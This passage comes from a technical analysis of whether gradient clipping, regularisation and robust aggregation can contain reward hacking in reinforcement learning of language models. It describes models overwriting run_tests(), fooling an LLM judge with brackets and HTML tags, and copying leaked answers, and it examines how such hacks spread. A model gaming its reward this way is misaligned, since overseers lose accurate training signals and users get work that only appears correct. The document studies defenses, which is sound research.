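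The `run_tests()` hack might resemble the first case, since much of what follows is predictable once the model has begun to define the function. A first correct solution to a hard problem probably depends on several uncertain steps, which would give it the larger log-probability gradient. If so, a size filter would catch the correct solution before the hack. This is an inference from the token law, and testing it requires gradient norms measured in runs that learned to hack.

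A response's length also affects the size of its gradient. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 responses to a mathematics question and measured how far each response's gradient was from the average. Before any division by length, the squared distance grew in proportion to the number of tokens. If this random variation makes up most of a gradient, the norm grows with the square root of the length.

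Standard GRPO then divides each response's gradient by its length, which makes the norm proportional to one over the square root of the length. A 100-token response would have four times the gradient norm of a 1,600-token response with the same advantage. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens across responses, and the variant Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. Under both, the 1,600-token response would have four times the norm of the 100-token one. The same limit could therefore catch short hacks, such as hardcoded answers, under GRPO, but mostly long honest attempts under DAPO.

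### The advantage is largest for a lone success

Suppose a checker gives each response a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group pass. The mean reward is $p = k/G$, where $p$ is now the pass rate and not a token's probability. The variance is

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the advantages that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived for GRPO:

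$$\hat{A}_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

In a group of eight, these are:

| Passes | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total for all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

Any other two reward values give the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Some code uses the sample standard deviation instead of the population one, as the formula in *SPPO* (2026) does, which lowers the largest advantage from 2.65 to 2.47. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that the total advantage of the passes always equals that of the failures with the opposite sign.

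As in the earlier group of 16, a lone hack and a lone honest success have the same advantage, here 2.65, and both probably contain some unlikely tokens.

Some training methods deliberately increase the influence of lone successes. In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) sampled extra responses when every first attempt at a problem failed. In one configuration, they drew 20 more at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. They discarded the failures and stored the successes for repeated use. One success among 20 has an advantage of $\sqrt{19}$, or 4.36. Their full method beat GRPO by 36.5% on a geometry benchmark, and they argue that unlikely successes with high advantages are crucial for exploration. A filter that removed those successes would counteract their method. But the method identifies successes by reward alone, so it would also amplify a lone hack.

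A hack's first appearance gets a large advantage only when few of the other responses pass. If four of the other seven responses solve the problem honestly, the hack is one of five passes and its advantage is 0.77. If all seven solve it, every advantage is zero. So a size filter is most likely to catch a first hack on a hard problem, where a first honest success would also have a large advantage.

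### A hack's gradients shrink as it spreads

A hack with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each rollout appears about once in 156 batches of 64 rollouts. Until it first appears, a filter has no hack gradient to limit. EleutherAI's importance-sampling method would not predict the first appearance well, because it underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude early in training.

Once hacking starts to spread, both factors in the gradient norm shrink. Suppose that all the non-hacking responses in a group of eight fail, that one token decides whether a response hacks, and that the model's probability of writing that token equals the share of responses that hack. With one hack in the group, the token's gradient has a relative size of $2.65 \times 0.875$, or 2.32. With four hacks it is $1.00 \times 0.5$, or 0.50, and with seven it is $0.38 \times 0.125$, or 0.05. The whole rollout's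 norm may fall less, because the hack's other tokens may stay as unlikely as before, but the advantage alone falls sevenfold, from 2.65 to 0.38.

The total push towards the hack, by contrast, rises from 2.65 with one hack to 4.00 with four, because the number of hacks grows faster than each advantage shrinks. A fixed limit that caps each response's advantage at 1 removes 62% of the push when there is one hack and 42% when there are two. It removes nothing when there are four, although the total push is strongest then.

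A clipping limit set at a quantile of the gradient norms falls as the norms fall. But once most of the batch consists of hacks, the median norm is a typical hack's norm, so clipping to the median mainly shrinks the gradients of other responses.

### Honest responses among hacks

Suppose seven responses in a group of eight hack the tests and pass, while the eighth attempts the problem honestly and fails. The honest failure has an advantage of −2.65, and its tokens have become unlikely because the model now usually hacks. It will probably have the largest gradient in the group, which pushes the model away from honest attempts. A filter on gradient size weakens this push. Dropping the response and recomputing the baseline would remove the group's effect entirely, because the seven remaining rewards are equal.

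The same shielding is harmful when a group contains seven correct solutions and one genuine mistake, because it weakens a useful correction. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that the main gradient directions from negative-advantage responses were closer to those of the full update (an average angle of 28.0°) than those from positive-advantage responses were (40.5°). A filter that mostly shrinks large gradients from negative-advantage responses could therefore change the direction of training.

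Now suppose the eighth response is an honest success. With no failure in the group, the model doesn't learn from it. With six hacks, one honest success and one honest failure, all seven passes have an advantage of 0.38, but the honest success has less likely tokens than the hacks. If the deciding token has a probability of 0.75 for hacking and 0.125 for each honest response, the relative gradient sizes are:

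| Response | Unclipped | Clipped to the median | Fixed limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six hacks | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Honest success | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Honest failure | 2.32 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Clipping to the median removes 71% of the gradient from the honest success and none from the hacks. It also weakens the penalty on the honest failure, so its overall effect on honest behaviour is unclear. The fixed limit does better in this example because it shrinks only the failure's gradient. A filter that adapts to the batch can therefore make it harder for the model to return to honest solutions once a hack has spread widely.

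### Delay and prevention

A filter that only slows a hack may still be useful if training ends soon enough. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, track the hacked share $q$, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks, through its log-odds:

$$z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\frac{dz}{dt}$$

If $z$ rises at a constant rate $r$, the hacked share follows a logistic curve, growing slowly at first and fastest when it reaches one half. Going from 1% to 50% means raising $z$ from −4.60 to 0, which takes $4.60/r$ steps. That is 46 steps at a rate of 0.1 per step, or 460 if clipping keeps the rate ten times lower throughout.

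After 200 steps, almost all rollouts in the unfiltered run would be hacks, compared with about 7% in the filtered run. The filtered run's share would still be growing, and further training would start from 7% instead of 1%. Someone who stopped at step 200 might wrongly conclude that the filter had prevented the hack.

Real delays are likely to be shorter, because the hack's gradients shrink as it spreads and a fixed limit stops reducing them. If the tenfold slowdown lasts only until the hacked share reaches 5%, the hack needs about 195 steps to reach 50%. Adam could also shorten the delay. If it weakened the slowdown to about threefold throughout, as in the earlier example with random variation, the hack would reach 50% in about 145 steps.

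The constant rate is a simplification. Moya and colleagues model plain policy-gradient training in continuous time, without GRPO's normalised advantages, and in their model the rate depends on the current policy. One term grows with the hacked share if the other quantities stay fixed, so hacking can speed up as it spreads. (Their condition for growth matters again when the question is how to tell hacks from rare skills.)

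Clipping can prevent a hack altogether if other training updates already make the hack less likely. Suppose reinforcement raises the hack's log-odds by 0.12 per step, while updates from other problems lower them by 0.02, for a net rise of 0.1. If clipping cuts the increase tenfold and leaves the decrease unchanged, the log-odds instead fall by 0.008 per step, and the odds of hacking halve about every 87 steps. Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment showed this kind of downward pressure on narrowly rewarded wrong answers, but the `run_tests()` hack would meet much less of it.

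A legitimate method that works on only a few problems might also gain 0.12 per step from its successes and lose 0.02 to updates from other problems. Without the filter the model would learn it, but with the filter the method would gradually disappear.

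## Gradient size in training runs that learned to hack

The formulas predict that each hacking rollout's gradient shrinks as a hack spreads, while the combined push towards the hack grows. Few experiments can test this, because researchers who tracked gradient size during hacking mostly recorded the batch norm, the length of the averaged gradient. Per-sample clipping and trimming by size depend instead on rollout norms, the lengths of the separate gradients being averaged, and these can move in the opposite direction to the batch norm.

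### The batch gradient grew as a model began to fool its judge

The clearest case comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The judge, another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was given the problem, the correct answer and the trained model's response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. The reward was this score plus some bonuses for correct formatting.

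Without a safeguard, the smaller model soon learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The batch's gradient norm increased as the hacking began.

The researchers compared this run with two safeguards. A KL penalty, the usual one, lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Gradient regularisation penalises a large batch norm. They also repeated the training with a rule-based checker in place of the judge. Test accuracies were:

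| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

With the judge and no safeguard, training left the larger model far worse than it had been at the start.

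All of these runs, including the ones that hacked, clipped the batch gradient to a norm of 1.0, so the most common setting for global-norm clipping did not prevent this hack. A lower limit might have been more effective, but the runs used Adam, which cancels any constant reduction in gradient size. Replacing Adam would not be enough by itself. When Li and colleagues repeated their multiplication experiment with plain gradient descent, the hacked share of rewarded answers still rose from 5% to 100% as more problems accepted the same wrong answer.

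### A larger batch gradient does not require larger rollout gradients

The batch gradient's norm depends on both the sizes of the rollout gradients and how closely they align. Suppose a batch has 64 rollouts whose gradients all have norm 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Their average has a norm of 0.125. If 16 of the rollouts adopt the same hack and their gradients align exactly, the norm of the average more than doubles, to 0.27. Every rollout gradient still has a norm of 1, so a filter on rollout norms can't distinguish the hacking rollouts from the others.

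A true outlier can have much less effect on the batch norm. If one of the 64 perpendicular gradients has norm 5 and the others have norm 1, the batch norm is 0.147, only 17% higher than if all 64 had norm 1.

The training algorithm could have produced the same pattern in the judge experiment. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, and sampled eight responses per prompt. If a hack earns 1 and any other response earns 0, a lone hack has an advantage of 0.875. When four of the eight responses are hacks, each has an advantage of 0.5, but their advantages sum to 2.0. The batch's gradient norm could therefore have risen while the gradient of each hacking rollout was shrinking.

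The experiment did not measure rollout norms, so it can't show whether this happened. Wang and colleagues made the one comparison of single responses while developing gradient fingerprints. They found no clear difference in gradient norm between hacking and non-hacking responses, which is discouraging for size filters.

### Why hacks might sit at sharp optima

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks often correspond to sharp optima of the proxy reward, where small changes to the model's parameters greatly reduce the reward. At a flat optimum, such changes barely reduce it.

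They start from the established result in supervised learning that penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat optima. They then show that, under certain assumptions, a model at a flat optimum rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, the proxy must be wrong about at least one response in such a pair.

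The paper turns this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses sampled from the model lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but have proxy rewards that differ by more than $K$. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance, so that the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most $L\delta$. If $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, then

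$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2\big(s(K) - s(L\delta)\big)^2 P, \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $s$ converts a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. For example, if the true rewards of a pair differ by at most 0.5 and the proxy rewards by more than 3, $s$ is at most about 0.62 for the true reward and more than 0.95 for the proxy. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

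The bound shows that sharp differences in the proxy reward imply errors, but not the converse. The argument also assumes that responses vary continuously and that there is a meaningful distance between them, and neither assumption fits text well.

The researchers therefore tested the connection on language models that summarised Reddit posts. They used reference resets, a variant of the KL penalty that periodically makes the current model the new point of comparison. After each reset, the batch norm spiked while the reward rose quickly, then fell once the reward had levelled off. Sharpness, measured as the largest loss of reward under 32 small random changes to the parameters, also fell, as did the reward model's error on the responses the language model was then producing.

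This supports the link between batch norm and reward accuracy, but it also makes the batch norm an unreliable sign of hacking. The norm spiked after every reset, so an alarm triggered by spikes would go off repeatedly during a run that was going well. In the same experiments, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not raise it as much. Resets made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already won 82.5% of comparisons.

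*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for hacking in image generators. There, training follows gradients computed through the reward model, so a sharp reward surface can directly push the generator towards images that score well for bad reasons. The paper proposes using gradients from a flattened version of the reward model. A sharp reward surface has a less direct effect in GRPO because the trainer receives only a score.

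### How penalising the norm works

Let $J(\phi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a model with parameters $\phi$. Gradient regularisation maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma \lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the gradient of the penalty exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

```
g1 = gradient of the loss at phi
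g2 = gradient of the loss at phi + epsilon * g1
update phi using g1 + gamma * (g2 - g1) / epsilon
```

The loss is the negative of the reward, so the second gradient comes from a point with slightly lower reward. The trainer reuses the same responses for both gradients. In the mathematics experiments $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ were both 0.001, so the last line reduces to `g2`, and the trainer updates the current model with the gradient computed at that point.

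The slope at the foot of a sharp peak gets steeper as the reward rises, so the gradient is smaller at the slightly worse point than at the current point, and the model climbs more slowly. On an even slope, the two gradients are nearly the same and the penalty has little effect.

Gradient regularisation can change the direction of the update as well as its length, without removing any rollout from the batch. Global-norm clipping only shortens the update, so the model still moves towards the same peak.

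The penalty also did not hold back progress on difficult problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a harder problem set, with rule-based rewards. In question categories where the original model answered fewer than 20% correctly, average accuracy rose from 11.7% to about 15% in the first 250 steps, with or without the penalty. By step 1,000 it had reached 16.2% with the penalty but fallen to 14.3% without it. This shows that restraining the batch norm need not harm learning on problems the model usually fails. It provides little evidence about the rarest skills, because the model could already solve some problems in these categories.

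The method added little to the running time. On MATH, it raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The KL penalty could reduce accuracy more. With the rule-based checker, it reduced the smaller GSM8K model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Li and colleagues also found that a strong KL penalty reduced accuracy, from 97.8% to 82.1%, when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem. The penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, which stopped training from suppressing those answers.

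### Flat but wrong optima

Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy reward has an optimum that is flat but wrong, gradient regularisation may favour it and could even cause reward hacking. In that case, they write, monitoring the gradient norm could also mislead. They did not observe this in their own experiments.

The `run_tests()` hack may well be a flat optimum. Many different fake tests earn full reward, and the solution beside them can be wrong in any way as long as it compiles, so small changes to the response would rarely reduce the reward. The batch's gradient norm also can't be used to detect hacking once every response hacks and earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero.

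Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested gradient regularisation on another hack that probably has a flat optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems, using a setup from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* in which the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, so the model can earn full reward by copying it. They measured the true reward by removing the loophole and testing whether the model could still solve the problems.

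With plain reinforcement learning, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked and then collapsed:

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted-direction projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
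| Trusted-direction projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted-direction projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The same was true of sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method that trains the model to do well even under the most harmful small change to its parameters. A test after one epoch (one pass through the training problems) would therefore have been misleading.

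### Why the penalty worked in one setup and not the other

The type of loophole may explain the different results. Brackets and HTML tags fooled one small judge, and slightly different text might not have fooled it. Copying a leaked answer works on every problem, whatever reasoning the model writes around it. Fooling the judge is therefore more likely to have a sharp optimum than copying the answer. Neither paper compared the sharpness of the two hacks, so this is a guess.

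The training settings also differed. Deng and colleagues used a larger model and a learning rate of 0.00001, twice the rate in Ackermann and colleagues' gradient-regularised runs. They also kept a weak KL penalty in every run, while Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularisation. Deng and colleagues do not state how strong their gradient penalty was, and a stronger one might have delayed the hack longer. The GSM8K results also do not rule out a collapse later in training.

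### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Trusted-direction projection, the method that preserved the true reward, filters gradients by direction and ignores their size. Deng and colleagues developed it after comparing a clean training run with one in which the model learned to hack. For each weight matrix, they compared the main direction in which training had changed the weights by step 20 with the main direction by step 80. In the clean run, the two directions had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity was below 0.1.

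To use the method, the trainer first fine-tunes the model briefly on clean data. For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition then finds the $K$ output directions in which this warm-up changed the weights most. During reinforcement learning, the trainer replaces each gradient matrix $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ weights them by how much they mattered in the warm-up. The trainer discards the rest of the gradient. With $K = 1$, the model did not reach the saturated hacking level within 400 steps. With $K = 5$ or $K = 10$, it did not hack until step 200.

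Projection can block a hack even if its gradients are small, which no size filter can do. But it needs clean data to learn the trusted directions, and it also blocks a legitimate skill that depends on a direction missing from the warm-up. There was no sign of blocked skills on the mathematics problems, where the peak true reward was slightly higher with projection than without it. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

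### Capping rollout gradients for a simulated robot

The best recent source of evidence on the rollout norm itself is a robotics experiment that did not involve hacking. In *Trust What Repeats*, Dang and Edelkamp (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements. Their trainer used a world model, a neural network that predicts how the robot's state will change, to simulate thousands of rollouts. It then calculated how changing each action would alter the predicted return. Dang and Edelkamp measured the norm of this action gradient for every rollout.

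In the baseline system, about 0.5% of rollouts had gradient norms more than 30 times the batch median. These rollouts accounted for 22% of the summed norms and 96% of the summed squared norms. A few rollouts also dominated in the customer-service language model, but to a lesser degree.

Dang and Edelkamp ran two tests of whether these large gradients contained useful information. In the redraw test, they generated two imagined rollouts from each of 32,768 starting states, with different random sensor noise, and measured how much of one gradient reappeared in the other. For rollouts with norms up to three times the median, 79% to 92% of the gradient repeated. For rollouts with norms between 5 and 30 times the median, the average norm was 10 times the median, but the part that repeated was only about 2.6 times the median.

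The second test used the simulator. The researchers shifted the robot's actions slightly along the gradient and compared the actual change in return with the change that the world model had predicted:

| Rollout norm, relative to the batch median | Share of the predicted change that occurred |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 3 | 89% |
| 3 to 10 | 45% |
| 10 to 30 | 7% |
| Above 30 | 0% |

Both tests suggested that the useful part of a gradient stops growing at a few times the median. Dang and Edelkamp therefore clipped each sample's gradient at 10 times the batch median.

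The cap affected about 1% of rollouts. With the rest of the setup unchanged, adding it raised the average return on unseen movements from 0.920 to 0.950, where 1 is perfect tracking. Return improved on 99.6% of the test clips. The full method, which also changed which movements the robot practised, reached the baseline's final performance in half the training time.

### Lower caps harmed the hardest movements

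Dang and Edelkamp also tried different caps on a smaller library of 18,237 clips. They counted the clips on which the robot kept falling in repeated tests late in training:

| Rule | Average return | Clips that kept failing |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 30 times the median | 0.9741 | 0 |
| Cap at 10 times the median | 0.9755, 0.9754 | 2, 3 |
| Cap at 3 times the median | 0.9755, 0.9752 | 21, 36 |
| Same norm for every rollout | 0.9739, 0.9741 | 42, 36 |

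In a comparison of two runs, lowering the cap from 10 to 3 hardly changed the average return but increased the number of failing clips roughly tenfold. Large gradients came mainly from difficult starting states, so tighter clipping removed much of what the robot needed to learn the hardest movements. Judging a filter on a language model by average accuracy is risky for the same reason, since the model could lose rare skills while its average stays the same.

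Clipping also did more harm early in training. A cap of 10 removed 3.6% of the repeatable part of the gradients at iteration 4,000, compared with about 1% at iteration 25,000. A defence against reward hacking would have to work early too, before a new hack spreads.

One remedy was to sample difficult starting states more often and give each of their rollouts less weight. This spreads the same expected gradient over more rollouts, so the cap removes less of it. In one comparison on the smaller library, this remedy reduced the number of failing clips from 43 to 2. A language-model trainer could similarly sample more responses to hard prompts, but a hack would also have more chances to appear.

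The case for capping does not carry over directly to reward hacking. The robot's largest gradients were unreliable because the world model wrongly predicted the effects of the actions. But a reward hack does earn the reward that training assigns to it. The checker would normally give the same hacking response the same reward again, so a test like the one in the simulator would confirm the gradient.

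Sampling a second response to the same prompt would not separate hacks from rare skills either. A hack that occurs once in a thousand responses would probably not appear again, and neither would an equally rare correct solution.

### Ratio clipping when the rewards are wrong

Two experiments with the ratio clip, which limits changes in token probability and not gradient norms, also bear on whether clipping can protect a model from bad rewards. The first used a diffusion model, which builds an image over many steps. Under the baseline training method, gradient sizes differed about 20-fold between steps, and *GRPO-Guard* reduced this to about 2.5-fold to prevent the model from over-optimising at any one step. The comparison is between steps in making an image, so it does not show that hacked images have larger gradients than others.

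El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tested the ratio clip on a language model with faulty rewards. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K for 50 steps and randomly flipped some of the rewards, so that some wrong answers counted as right and some right answers as wrong. They compared no ratio clip, the usual PPO range of 0.2 in each direction, the DAPO range of 0.2 below and 0.28 above, and a tight range of 0.1 below and 0.15 above. They also tried a correction that estimates the two error rates and adjusts the rewards. Accuracy on the true task was:

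| Method | 10% of wrong answers accepted, 20% of right answers rejected | 20% and 30% | 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratio clip | 51.3% | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| PPO range | 57.0% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| DAPO range | 57.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Tight range | 50.3% | 43.6% | 34.4% |
| PPO range with reward correction | 61.0% | 58.8% | 56.2% |

Moderate clipping improved accuracy by about six percentage points, while tight clipping did worse than no clipping. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping stabilises training but cannot replace the correction, which added another four to eight points in the PPO setting.

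The correction changes a reward $\tilde r$ to

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. Under Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels the $\rho^+$ in the numerator. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction therefore multiplies all the advantages by one constant, which is 1.43 at the lowest error rates in the table and 3.33 at the highest. This makes the reward count for more against the KL penalty, but it does not change which responses the reward favours.

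A constant is enough here because the errors are random. They weaken the average reward gradient, but it still points towards correct answers because those remain more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones. A model can't learn to produce random errors in its favour, but it can learn to overwrite `run_tests()` or copy a leaked answer, which the checker wrongly rewards each time.

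## What robust aggregation removes and what it assumes

Researchers developed robust aggregation for errors that, unlike random reward errors, do not cancel out. Its guarantees hold for corrupted gradients of any size and direction, as long as few enough gradients are corrupted and the rest are similar enough to each other. Reward hacking tends to violate both conditions.

### One bad gradient can control an average

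In the standard setting, a server trains one model with the help of $n$ workers, which may be machines in a data centre or people's phones. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data, and the server combines the gradients to update the model. Up to $f$ of the workers are Byzantine, meaning that they are faulty or hostile and can send any vector. The server doesn't know which ones they are.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that one Byzantine worker can make any weighted average of the gradients equal any vector $U$. For example, if the gradients from 63 workers add up to $s$, the 64th worker can send $64U - s$, which makes the plain average exactly $U$.

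To apply the theory to reward hacking, we can treat each rollout as a worker and each hack as a corrupted worker. A hack is much less dangerous than a Byzantine worker, because its gradient comes from text the model wrote, and in a group of $G$ rollouts its advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each gradient coordinate across workers. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves error bounds for both. The bound for the trimmed mean requires $k$ to be at least the number of corrupted workers, whereas the median needs no estimate of that number.

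Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole gradients. For each gradient, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, then uses the gradient with the lowest total as the update. With 64 rollouts and $f = 3$, it scores each gradient against its 59 nearest neighbours and discards all but one of the 64. It also has to compute 2,016 distances between vectors that, for a language model, have billions of entries. (A variant averages several low-scoring gradients instead of keeping one.)

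A rule's breakdown point is the share of corrupted gradients at which its guarantee fails completely. For the median and the trimmed mean it is one half, so with 64 gradients they can tolerate at most 31 corrupted ones. Krum needs $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of corrupted gradients and $n$ is the total, so it can tolerate at most 30. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to tolerate any $f < n/2$. No rule can do better, because when half the gradients are corrupted, the server can't distinguish them from the honest half.

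### How far the result can be from the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common measure for these rules. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any gradients $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. The condition has to hold for every such set because any of them might be the honest one. It limits the squared error to $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest gradients. For the trimmed mean, the proved constant is

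$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

With $n = 64$ and $f = 3$, this is $\frac{18}{58} \times \left(1 + \frac{3}{58}\right)$, or 0.33. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.05 here. The proved constants get much worse as $f$ approaches 32:

| Corrupted gradients out of 64 | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum | Lower limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.42 | 6.31 | 0.05 |
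| 20 | 9.17 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 0.83 |
| 31 | 1,535 | 1,089 | 99 | 15.5 |

Even the smallest of these constants may give a guarantee too weak to be useful in reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, every honest gradient has norm 1, but only a tenth of it lies in the shared task direction and the rest cancels across the batch. The honest average therefore has norm 0.1, while the variance is 0.99. With three corrupted rollouts, the trimmed mean's guarantee allows an error of norm 0.57, almost six times the norm of the honest average, so the update could point in the wrong direction without violating the guarantee. Actual errors will usually be smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

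### The number of hacks does not stay fixed

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) showed that an aggregation rule can have unlimited error if $f$ is set below the true number of corrupted workers. Setting $f$ too high also increases the error, even if nothing is corrupted. For the trimmed mean on a clean batch of 64, $\kappa$ is 0.05 at $f = 3$ and 0.45 at $f = 20$. When a hack is very rare, the filter therefore distorts every batch even though almost none of them contain the hack.

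Most of this theory also assumes that the corrupted workers are a fixed group. In reinforcement learning, one policy produces every rollout, so an update that makes a hack more likely raises $f$ in later batches. In the LeetCode runs, hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers. Once hacks make up most of a batch, a rule that discards the minority removes the honest responses.

GRPO creates a further problem that has no counterpart among workers, because honest failures can push the model towards a hack. Return to the group of eight in which one token decides whether a response hacks, and every response that doesn't hack fails. If $p$ is the share of hacks, the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the log-odds of hacking is $1-p$ for a hack and $-p$ for a failure. Failures have negative advantages, so multiplying by the advantage makes their contributions positive too:

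| Hacks in the group | Each hack's gradient | Each failure's gradient | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 2.32 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

So there is no honest majority to counteract the hack. The median cuts the push towards a lone hack to a seventh, which would delay the hack, but the median has no effect when exactly half the group hacks. With seven hacks, it again cuts the push to a seventh, but by then the hack has already taken over. It would also cut the push towards a lone correct solution to a seventh.

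### Honest rollouts do not resemble one another

Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes that the honest gradients are independent samples from one distribution. With 64 workers, three of them corrupted, it also requires the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient to be less than about a twelfth of the true gradient's length. In the example with mostly cancelling gradients, that distance is ten times the length. A worker with plenty of data can reduce the distance by averaging over more samples, but a rollout can't because it is a single sample.

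Real tasks also differ in what they teach, and this lowers the breakdown point. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the variance between honest workers be as large as $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \bar g \rVert^2$, where $\bar g$ is the honest average. The breakdown point then falls from $1/2$ to

$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

Suppose 64 tasks have gradients as varied as in the example, and their variance stays proportional to $\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$ throughout training. Then $B^2$ is 99 and the breakdown point is about 1%, which is less than one task in 64.

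Differences between workers can cause serious harm even when nobody is corrupted. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest workers. They made each successive digit rarer than the last, and compared workers with similar data against workers with different data. They also tested a repair called bucketing:

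| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 93.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 95.59% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 97.34% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.75% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Centred clipping limits each gradient's distance from a reference vector.

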